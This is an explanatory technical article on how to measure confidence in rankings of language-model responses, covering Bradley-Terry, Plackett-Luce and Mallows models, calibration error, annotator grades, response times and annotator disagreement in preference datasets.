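# Confidence Estimates for Rankings of Language Model Responses

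## What confidence in a ranking can mean

A confidence estimate for a ranking measures how far one can trust the order of its items. Here the items are responses that language models give to a prompt. Running the same prompt four times will usually produce four different responses. Developers rank these responses to train models, to choose which one a user sees, and to compare systems. The order A, B, C, D looks the same whether A is far better than the rest or a coin toss decided every place. Confidence in such an order can refer to several quite different measures, and a ranking can do well on one and badly on another.

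### Where rankings come from and where they go

Rankings of model responses originally came from human annotators. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chat assistants, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, each a judgment that one response is better than another, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI trained on these comparisons, but those from the same prompt overlap heavily, and shuffling them into the data as if they were independent led to overfitting. OpenAI therefore kept each prompt's comparisons together and averaged their losses.

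Human raters are slow and expensive, so most rankings now come from models. A reward model is trained on human preferences to take in a prompt and one response and output a single number. Sorting the numbers gives the order. A judge model is an ordinary language model instructed to assess responses. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes three ways to get an order from a judge. The judge can score each response separately, say from 1 to 10, it can write out the whole order at once, or it can choose between the responses two at a time, after which a vote or tournament combines the choices. The method matters for confidence because gaps between scores and contradictions among pairwise choices can indicate uncertainty, while an order written out once shows neither.

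Lambert reports that synthetic preference data does about as well as human data in academic studies, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

The rankings then have three uses, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In training, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then adjust the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, without any retraining. In arena-style evaluation, two language models answer the same prompt, a person or a judge model picks the better answer, and many such picks produce a leaderboard. The effect of a ranking mistake depends on the use. Mixing up third and fourth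 place does not change the result of best-of-N sampling, but in training on pairs it is a wrong label like any other.

### Three models of how orders arise

To put a probability on an order, one needs an account of how orders come about. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, handles two responses at a time. It gives each response i a score rᵢ, and the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference:

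P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

Suppose four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have rewards 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0. A leads B by 1.0, so A beats B with probability 0.73. B leads C by only 0.2, so B beats C with probability 0.55, barely better than chance. Adding ten to all four rewards would not change these probabilities. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise data can identify differences between rewards but not their absolute level.

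The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to full orders. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step a response's chance is its share of the exponentiated rewards still in play. Writing a, b, c and d for the four rewards, the probability of the order A, B, C, D is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d)) × exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d)) × exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(d))

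The exponentiated rewards for A, B, C and D are 7.39, 2.72, 2.23 and 0.37. A therefore comes first with probability 7.39/12.70, or 0.58. B is the best of the remaining three with probability 0.51, and C then beats D with probability 0.86. Multiplying these gives the full ranking a probability of 0.26. If all 24 possible orders were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.04.

With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With more, it also captures the ranking's joint structure. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for robots, notes that breaking a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards this structure. In the running example, multiplying the six pairwise probabilities as if the comparisons were independent gives 0.22 instead of 0.26. Some of the probability has gone to cycles, which are sets of comparisons that no order can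 satisfy, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Researchers apply the Plackett-Luce model to human rankings as well as to reward scores. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on tuning language models to individual users, fits it to participants' rankings of competing language models and also analyses their first choices alone.

Plackett-Luce's central assumption, that the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is on the list, causes a known weakness. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of A to the four responses. Raters who preferred B to A should also prefer B to the copy, so B's chance of coming first should stay at about 0.21. Under Plackett-Luce, it drops to 0.14. This matters in practice because language models often produce near-copies.

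The Mallows model starts from the other end, with an order instead of scores. It assumes a central order τ and makes other orders less likely the further they lie from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kendall distance d, the number of pairs that two orders place in opposite ways. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, write the probability of an order π in this form:

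P(π) = exp(−λ · d(π, τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible orders, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The dispersion parameter λ controls how widely orders scatter around the central one. In practice, researchers alternate between estimating τ and λ, holding the other fixed. At λ = 0, all 24 orders of four responses are equally likely. At λ = 1, the central order has probability 0.31, and each pair that an order reverses relative to the central one multiplies its probability by 0.37.

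A single λ for the whole ranking is convenient but crude. It shows how much doubt there is, without showing which part of the ranking is in doubt. Three orders differ from A, B, C, D by one swap of neighbours, and Mallows with λ = 1 gives each of them probability 0.12. Plackett-Luce uses the reward scores to locate the doubt. With the rewards above, it gives probability 0.21 to the order that swaps B and C, 0.14 to the one that swaps A and B, and 0.04 to the one that swaps C and D.

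### Four readings of "overall confidence"

Someone who asks how confident a ranking is could want any of four things.

Read literally, confidence in a ranking is the probability that its exact order is correct, which is 0.26 in the example. That seems low, but it is well above the 0.04 for a random order. Exact-order probabilities become harder to interpret as lists grow. Ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so even an excellent model will give the true one a tiny probability. Thies and colleagues doubt that any practitioner would care whether the probability of a very unlikely ranking of ten items is 0.00001 or 0.00002. The exact-order probability is still useful in training. Lambert describes a loss function, used for the early open models Starling 7B and 34B, that increases the Plackett-Luce probability of the complete order that labelers gave.

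The probability of the exact order also treats all misses alike, whether a rater only swaps B and C or reverses the whole ranking to D, C, B, A. The spread of orders around a central one accounts for the size of the disagreement. In the Mallows model, λ measures this spread. With reward scores, one can instead add up each pair's probability of being in the wrong order, which gives the expected number of misordered pairs. In the example, this is 1.26 out of six, compared with three out of six for random orders.

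A statistician may prefer a confidence set of rankings to a single number. The set contains every order that the data do not rule out at a stated error level. Avelar Menendez (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, constructs one for leaderboards of language models. The method puts confidence intervals around the difference in score between each pair of models, wide enough to hold for all pairs at once. It ranks one model above another only if the interval for their difference excludes zero, so the result is a partial order when some pairs remain unranked. A rougher version works for the running example. If each reward has a margin of error of 0.4 either way, only the intervals of B and C overlap, and the set contains two orders: A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D.

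For best-of-N sampling, only the chance that the top choice is right matters. Under Plackett-Luce, A comes first with probability 0.58, meaning that a rater who behaves as the model predicts has a 58% chance of putting A first. If the rewards are correct, A is certain to be the best response on average, so choosing it is right even though a particular rater has a 42% chance of preferring another response.

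*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge's scores can correlate reasonably well with reference scores even when its top choice is usually wrong. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers, with four candidate responses to each. An August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across the whole collection, which many teams would accept. Its top choice was correct for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Most of the variation in both sets of scores lay between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The judge's scores tracked which prompts drew good answers in general, which does not help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt.

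One can calculate why the four readings differ. Suppose raters could always tell that B is better than C, and otherwise ordered the responses exactly as before. The probability of the exact order would rise from 0.26 to 0.47, and the expected number of misplaced pairs would fall from 1.26 to 0.81. A's chance of coming first would stay at 0.58, because the near-tie between B and C doesn't affect how A is ranked. Discarding rankings with a low exact-order probability will therefore remove many whose top choice is sound.

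They also respond differently to more data. With a margin of error of 0.7 on each reward, the intervals for A, B and C all overlap and D is clearly last, so the confidence set contains six orders. Margins of error typically shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so about three times as much data reduces the margin to 0.4 and the set to two orders. Separating B from C takes a margin below 0.1, which requires roughly fifty times the original data. The set then contains only one order, but the probability that the next rater produces exactly that order is still 0.26.

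### Split people and ignorant models

That last contrast reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the preferences themselves, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Suppose one response is short and blunt, another is long and careful, and half of all readers prefer each. A thousand more votes would measure the 50:50 split more precisely but would not change it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or a limited model, and more data could reduce it. Suppose a reward model trained on comparisons of recipes and Python code has to compare two answers about Welsh contract law. Lawyers might agree at once on which answer is better, and training the model on a few hundred of their verdicts would bring its judgments into line with theirs.

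One can measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, at least roughly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains several models to estimate the value of the same action and uses their disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It also collects several human ratings of that action and uses the raters' disagreement as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

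*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that report their own uncertainty, combines the two kinds in one calculation. Each comparison is still a weighted coin toss, as in Bradley-Terry, but the coin's weight is uncertain. The highest plausible chance that A beats B is calculated from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lowest from the opposite ends. With margins of 0.4, the running example's 0.73 becomes a range from 0.55 to 0.86. For B against C, the range is 0.35 to 0.73, so either could be the favourite.

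A bare reward score has no such range, so a small gap between two scores is hard to interpret. Two responses with equal rewards have a predicted win rate of 0.5, which can arise in at least three ways. The responses may be equally good, for example if they give the same advice in different words. People may be split, with half strongly preferring each response. Or the model's training data may contain nothing relevant to the difference between the responses. Either response will do in the first case, the second calls for finding out which kind of reader is asking, and the third calls for collecting more labels.

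Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trace part of the problem to the Bradley-Terry formula. Its noise has a fixed size, so a model can fit a divided vote only by shrinking the gap between the rewards. A natural solution is to give each response a mean reward and a standard deviation, so that a controversial response can have a wide distribution. But votes on pairs cannot determine both, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by five leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response are enough to determine the scale. One label records whether the response meets a low absolute standard of quality, and the other records whether it meets a high one.

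Letting raters declare a tie helps with the other confusion, between "equally good" and "split". Rao and Kupper's 1967 version of Bradley-Terry allows for ties. With sᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the probability that i wins outright is sᵢ / (sᵢ + θsⱼ), and the probability that neither response wins is the probability of a tie. At θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. At θ = 1.5, two equal responses each win 40% of the time and tie in the remaining 20%. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) fits this model to a judge model's repeated verdicts on which of two texts expresses more certainty. Since θ is one number for the whole dataset, it cannot be used to identify a particular pair as controversial, but the raw votes can. A pair that draws mostly ties is probably an even match, while two equal camps with hardly any ties indicate that the raters are split.

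Sometimes two responses get the same score only because the scale is too coarse. The judge in Landesberg's study could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and two-thirds of the comparisons between similar responses ended in a tie. Landesberg then asked the same judge to compare pairs directly, with "tie" still allowed as an answer. On 3,662 pairs where the scores had tied but the reference labels showed a preference, the judge chose one response 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. The judge could tell most of these responses apart despite scoring them equally, which is a good reason not to treat tied scores as a measure of doubt.

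### Whether the numbers can be believed

Every probability so far depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all four rewards, to 4.0, 2.0, 1.6 and −2.0, keeps the order the same but raises the chance that A beats B from 0.73 to 0.88 and the probability of the exact order from 0.26 to 0.47. A reward model with the wrong scale can still sort the responses correctly, so checking the order does not show whether the model's confidence is justified.

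A model's confidence is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Thies and colleagues explain this with weather forecasts. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. Similarly, when a calibrated model compares responses, raters choose the favourite in 73% of the pairs where the model gives it a 73% chance. Testing this requires grouping many predictions together, because a single comparison has only one outcome.

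Expected calibration error is the usual summary. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, takes the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages those differences with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Suppose a reward model has predicted the winner in 100 comparisons:

| Comparisons in bin | Average predicted chance that the favourite wins | Times the favourite won | Observed frequency | Difference |
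|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.00 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, so the predictions are off by seven percentage points on average. All of the error is overconfidence, and it is largest where the model is most certain. Neither fact can be seen from the 0.07 alone, so it helps to look at the bins too. The result also should not depend on which response comes first in the file, since a 73% chance for A over B is the same as a 27% chance for B over A. *RewardUQ* therefore enters every comparison twice, once in each direction.

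Low calibration error alone does not make a confidence signal useful. The favourites in the table won 64 times out of 100. A model that picked the same favourites and gave each a confidence of 0.64 would have an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores would be useless for deciding which judgments to double-check. For that, confidence has to be higher for the judgments that turn out right than for those that turn out wrong.

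## What human annotators record when they rank responses

Annotators usually know which of their choices were close. Whether a reward model can learn this depends on what annotators record and which of those records the developers use in training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, describe the labelling form that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first rated the overall quality of each response separately, from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt, and OpenAI encouraged them to declare ties between responses of similar quality. Both the ratings and the ties contained information about close calls, but the reward model's loss used neither. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, dropped the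 ties and trained on which response the annotator preferred in each remaining pair.

### Six pairs from one judgment

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. The six resulting pairs preserve the order completely, but they aren't independent evidence because they all come from one reading of four texts. Once the annotator has put A above B, B above C and C above D, the other three pairs follow, so the annotator may never have compared A with D. If the annotator overlooks a serious error in D and ranks it first, that one mistake makes all three pairs containing D wrong.

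This overlap is also behind the overfitting that OpenAI saw when it shuffled the pairs. Each response takes part in K−1 pairs, so a single pass through shuffled data updates the model three times on every response in a ranking of four, and eight times in a ranking of nine. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted quickly when it saw data repeatedly. Keeping a prompt's pairs together meant that the model scored each response only once per pass, and its accuracy on held-out data improved greatly. For four responses, the loss is

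loss = −(1/6) × sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over the six pairs.

In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) tested a judge model on 111,400 pairs built from only 480 responses. Sood warned that because the pairs overlap, confidence intervals that treat them as independent would exaggerate the precision of the result.

Grouping the pairs does not recover which choices were close. With the earlier rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, the six loss terms for the order A, B, C, D add up to 1.50, and the pair B over C contributes 0.60 of that. Training therefore pushes hardest to widen the smallest gap. This is desirable if the annotator saw a clear difference that the model has missed, but not if the annotator could hardly choose, and the label is the same in both cases. Declaring a tie would only have removed the pair, leaving no record that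 the annotator found B and C equal.

OpenAI found that the annotators who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement was 77.3% in a separate group who had produced none of the data and had not taken the screening test. We can infer little about individual labels from these averages. Agreement of about 73% would arise if every annotator picked the better response 84% of the time on every pair, in which case all labels would be equally trustworthy. It would also arise if 45% of pairs were obvious to everyone and annotators chose at random on the other 55%, in which case a record of which pairs were obvious would be very useful.

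### Recording doubt

Some earlier projects recorded whether annotators judged two options equal or could not compare them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The system recorded a tie as a 50:50 preference, which trains the reward model to give both clips the same reward, and discarded pairs that a contractor could not compare. Many later forms did not separate "equal" from "don't know".

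Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This keeps the predicted chance of either answer between 5% and 95%, which limits the harm from a wrong label. If the model scores one clip 5.0 higher than another and the label favours the lower-scoring clip, the loss is 2.9 instead of 5.0. But the assumed 10% was the same for every person and every pair, so it could not identify the doubtful labels.

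In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked about confidence most directly. Annotators compared two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers also labelled some of the comparisons themselves and worked out, for each annotator, the confidence level above which that person's labels should agree with theirs 80% of the time on average. Because each annotator had a separate threshold, the researchers did not have to assume that the same mark meant the same thing to everyone.

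Only labels above the thresholds were used to choose between reward models. The less confident labels were less useful for training, but including them was still better than omitting them, which makes sense because a label that is right 60% of the time still contains some information. The 80% target was fairly demanding, given that the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

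Collecting several labels per comparison is another way to learn how firm a preference is. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover as many comparisons as possible. Most teams that build preference datasets face the same choice, and if they collect only one label, the annotator's own report is the only sign of doubt.

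### Grades and margins

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 (Touvron et al., 2023). Annotators had to choose one of two responses and then grade how much better it was, rather than how sure they were. The four grades were significantly better, better, slightly better, and "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta used the grades to set a margin m in the loss for its helpfulness reward model:

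loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

Meta tried two sets of margins, the larger of which was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest. In the running example, the reward gap between A and B is 1.0, so the loss without a margin is 0.31. If the annotator called A significantly better, the loss rises to −log σ(1 − 3), or 2.13, and training pushes the two rewards apart much harder. The loss is 0.69 for "slightly better" and stays at 0.31 for the lowest grade.

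Meta compared the margins on held-out comparisons. The smaller set was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotator:

| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
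| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins improve accuracy only slightly, by at most 1.6 percentage points on the clearest pairs and half a point on average. Accuracy varies much more between grades. Even without margins, the reward model's choices matched 79% of the strongest labels and little more than half of the weakest. Meta's annotators also agreed with one another more often when the responses were clearly different. So the grades predict whether someone else would make the same choice.

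The margins also pushed reward scores towards two extremes, and the larger set of margins did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues suggested that future work look into calibration. Margins hurt calibration because they widen the reward gap between responses. For example, if 73% of annotators prefer A, the rest prefer B, and everyone calls the difference significant, ordinary Bradley-Terry training settles on a reward gap of 1.0, which correctly predicts a 73% win rate for A. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.5, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 97% win rate, so the model still ranks A first but is far too confident.

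An alternative is to multiply the loss by the grade. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on one of Nvidia's open preference datasets, uses factors of 1, 2 and 3. In the example above, every vote gets the same factor, so the best gap stays at 1.0 and the prediction at 73%. The scaled loss also gives slight preferences less influence, which helps because they contain more annotation errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), on a successor dataset, used the scaled loss to train its conventional reward models because that loss had worked better than the ordinary and margin versions.

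Researchers are still free to choose the number attached to each grade. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a project that had GPT-4o grade the pairs and gave "slightly better", "better" and "much better" the values 1, 3 and 10. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that it is unclear what view of human preferences would justify any of these formulas. It proposes ordinal regression, a standard statistical method that learns from the data how far apart the grades are. This seems better, since nobody knows in advance whether "much better" means three times or ten times as much as "slightly better".

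Some margins involve no human grades. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for role-playing chatbots and computes each pair's margin from the model itself. The margin is large when the model, used as a text generator, assigns a much higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. The paper calls this the model's confidence in the pair and reports a 13% improvement over ordinary Bradley-Terry training in ranking preferences. However, a response can be likely because it is conventional, so the margin measures how familiar the text is at least as directly as how sure anyone should be of the label, and it doesn't measure the annotator's doubt.

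### Strength from response times

Grading how strongly they prefer a response takes annotators extra effort. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer this strength from signals that are often available anyway, such as how long the annotator took to choose. Earlier research on decision-making found that people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger.

Response times also depend on many other factors, such as reading speed and response length, so a 40-second decision may be quick for one annotator and slow for another. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within small groups, which the paper calls strata, where such factors are roughly constant. A stratum might contain one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length. Within each stratum, the method uses only the order of the times. If someone takes a phone call in the middle of a comparison,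 that comparison counts as the slowest in its group, whether the call lasted two minutes or twenty.

The method then ranks whole comparisons by strength, much as an annotator ranks responses by quality. Each comparison has a strength s, the reward of the winner minus the reward of the loser. ResponseRank puts the comparisons in a stratum in order from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial last item with a strength of exactly zero. Training raises the Plackett-Luce probability of this order. For a fast comparison with strength s₁ and a slow one with strength s₂, the probability is

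exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), the artificial item's term. Both comparisons must rank above that item, so the loss is lower when the model scores the winner above the loser. The order of the two comparisons adds information about strength.

Suppose the model has s₁ = 0.2 and s₂ = 1.0, so the slow choice has the larger reward gap. The probability of the target order is 0.18, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 1.71. Swapping the two gaps raises the probability to 0.30 and lowers the loss to 1.20. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has a loss of 0.91 in both cases, because its loss doesn't depend on which comparison has the larger gap. When a stratum contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1), so developers can mix labels with and without a strength signal.

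Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial items whose true values they knew. They simulated choices and response times without noise, with random noise added to Bradley-Terry choices and to the times, and with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time until it triggers a decision. To imitate fast and slow annotators, they also divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied each group's times by a different factor. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data, and its predicted gaps in value correlated more strongly with the true gaps. The advantage shrank as the times became noisier. Shuffling the times made the results clearly worse, so the times contributed to the gain. A competing method that assumed a fixed formula linking time to strength did worse than Bradley-Terry because it ignored the differences in speed between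 groups.

The results were different with real annotations from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses and marked their preference as clear or slight. The researchers trained reward models with several signals of preference strength, repeated each experiment 30 times, and tested the models on held-out MultiPref comparisons and on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Response time performed poorly. The annotators also had to grade their preferences, assess separate qualities such as truthfulness, and justify their choices, and the researchers suspect that this extra work obscured any link between response time and preference strength. Using the stated grades improved the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, and the model matched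 Bradley-Terry's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs.

The improvements on MultiPref itself are harder to interpret. Even ResponseRank with random strengths beat the main Bradley-Terry baseline there, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. Random strengths did not help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there is more convincing. Further experiments on simulated robots and highway driving used the true difference in reward as the signal. ResponseRank generally led to better behaviour, but with five runs per setting the differences were often within the margin of error.

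ResponseRank works when the strength signal is good, but response time has not yet been shown to be a good signal for real comparisons of text. Agreement among annotators is the best signal, but it requires several annotators per pair, an expense that using response times was meant to avoid.

### Much better or surely better

The grades in Llama 2 and the times in ResponseRank are meant to show how strong a preference is. Preference strength is related to confidence, because large differences are usually easier to see, but the two don't always match. If two responses are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, any annotator would be certain which is better and would also say that the difference is small. If two answers to a medical question recommend different doses of a drug, one may be far better than the other, but an annotator without medical training cannot tell which.

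On the nine-point scale for summaries, an annotator would mark the spelling pair at the confident end and the medical pair near the middle. Llama 2's scale has no suitable grade for the medical pair, because its lowest grade combines "negligibly better" with "unsure". An annotator who is unsure has to pick the same grade as one who thinks the difference hardly matters. The loss then applies a margin of zero to both labels.

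The Bradley-Terry model also conflates strength and confidence, because it represents both with a single reward gap. If every annotator prefers the correctly spelled response, the model fits a very large gap, although the difference in quality is tiny. This may be why agreement was a better signal than stated strength in the MultiPref experiments, since Bradley-Terry predicts how people will vote and agreement measures how they voted. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest other reasons for the weak result from stated grades. Self-reports are noisy, and the uneven mix of clear and slight labels limited the data, because a ranking by strength can use only comparisons with different grades.

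One can also give strength and doubt separate places in the model. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level q:

P(i beats j) = σ((rᵢ − rⱼ) / q)

Votes alone cannot determine this noise level or a separate standard deviation for each response. Grades can determine the noise level if each grade corresponds to a known margin, but Khorasani and colleagues prove that this works only when the margins do not simply add up. For example, if A beats B by one grade and B beats C by one, the noise level can be determined when A beats C by three grades but not when A beats C by two. A single comparison is never enough, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses.

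Khorasani and colleagues train a small network on thousands of prompts to estimate the noise level from the prompt. Language models trained with these estimates beat similar models trained with a constant noise level on 57.7% of 800 test prompts, as scored by a reward model. This is a useful improvement, but Khorasani and colleagues caution that the estimates may reflect difficult tasks or errors in the auxiliary models as well as uncertain annotators. A low estimate for a prompt is therefore weak evidence that its annotators were sure.

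### Asking the same person again

The simplest way to test a graded label is to ask the same person to judge again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, did this on a small scale. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on personal information about them. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

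Participants preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. Participants' failure to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences is more striking. They were judging answers to their own questions, so no one else's taste was involved and no expert could have corrected them. Some of these failures may have been changes to "about the same" rather than full reversals.

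*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' labels range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is worded, to answers that reflect no preference at all. It adds that researchers lack the tools to tell where a given label falls in this range. Repeating some of the questions can show how reliable each grade is on average, but not whether a particular "slightly better" was a weak but real preference or a guess.

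The memory study responded by keeping only the "much better" labels, 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgments, for both training and testing. That is sensible for testing, because a model should not be penalised for disagreeing with a choice that the annotator might reverse three days later. But the summarisation project suggests that the study may have discarded useful training data.

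## When annotators disagree about the order

Repeated labels from one person show only how consistent that person is, so finding out whether people agree requires labels from several people on the same pair. Until 2024, this was hard to study because the makers of public preference datasets had either collected one label per pair or merged several labels into one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind two datasets and examined the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

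### What people disagree about

MultiPref, the dataset from the ResponseRank experiments, has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could also declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They call a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging.

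These shares do not prove that people have different tastes, since a pair counts as divergent if even one of four annotators dissents. Suppose all annotators had the same idea of quality but each picked the better response only 84% of the time, the accuracy that would explain OpenAI's 73% agreement rate. At least one of four annotators would then dissent on about half of all pairs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore read diverging examples by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes:

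| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
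| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Length is the most common cause. For a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53. Another cause is an underspecified prompt, such as one that told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

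Errors contributed to a minority of cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Their evidence is a little too weak to establish this, because they inferred the causes from the examples and each vote on a pair came from a different person. A disagreement about length could come from two people with firm and opposite tastes, or from two people who hardly cared and picked at random.

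### Clear winners on split pairs

A useful confidence signal would be low on pairs that split the annotators. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, either on the majority label for each pair or on every annotator's label separately. They also gave the pairs to a judge model with a standard prompt from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the results for MultiPref. The middle columns give the average probability that the reward model assigned to the response it scored higher.

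| Pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label | Judge picked a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on the winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 43% |
| Annotators diverge | 0.80 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 76% |

The reward models are about as confident when people are split as when they agree. Training on every label lowers their confidence by a similar amount in both cases, so they learn how often people disagree on average but not which pairs they disagree about. Both the reward models and the judge respond to ties, so they can partly detect when two responses are evenly matched. On HelpSteer2, the judge picked a winner on 57% of diverging pairs and 65% of agreed ones, but the rate was also 65% on diverging pairs where both sides had significant preferences.

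The judge also tends to favor compliance over refusal. On split pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues then used one of their own models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that a judge model scores. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred compliance every time. A developer who chose a cautious policy would therefore lose points on questions where users are divided.

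### Two camps or no opinion

As with a single pair, average votes on a longer ranking can hide the difference between a split population and an indifferent one. Take three responses, A, B and C, and two groups of equal size. Everyone in one group ranks them A, B, C, and everyone in the other ranks them C, B, A. Compare this with a population of people who cannot tell the responses apart and order them at random:

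| | Two firm camps | Indifferent people |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B beats C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A beats C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Order A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Order C, B, A | 0.50 | 0.17 |
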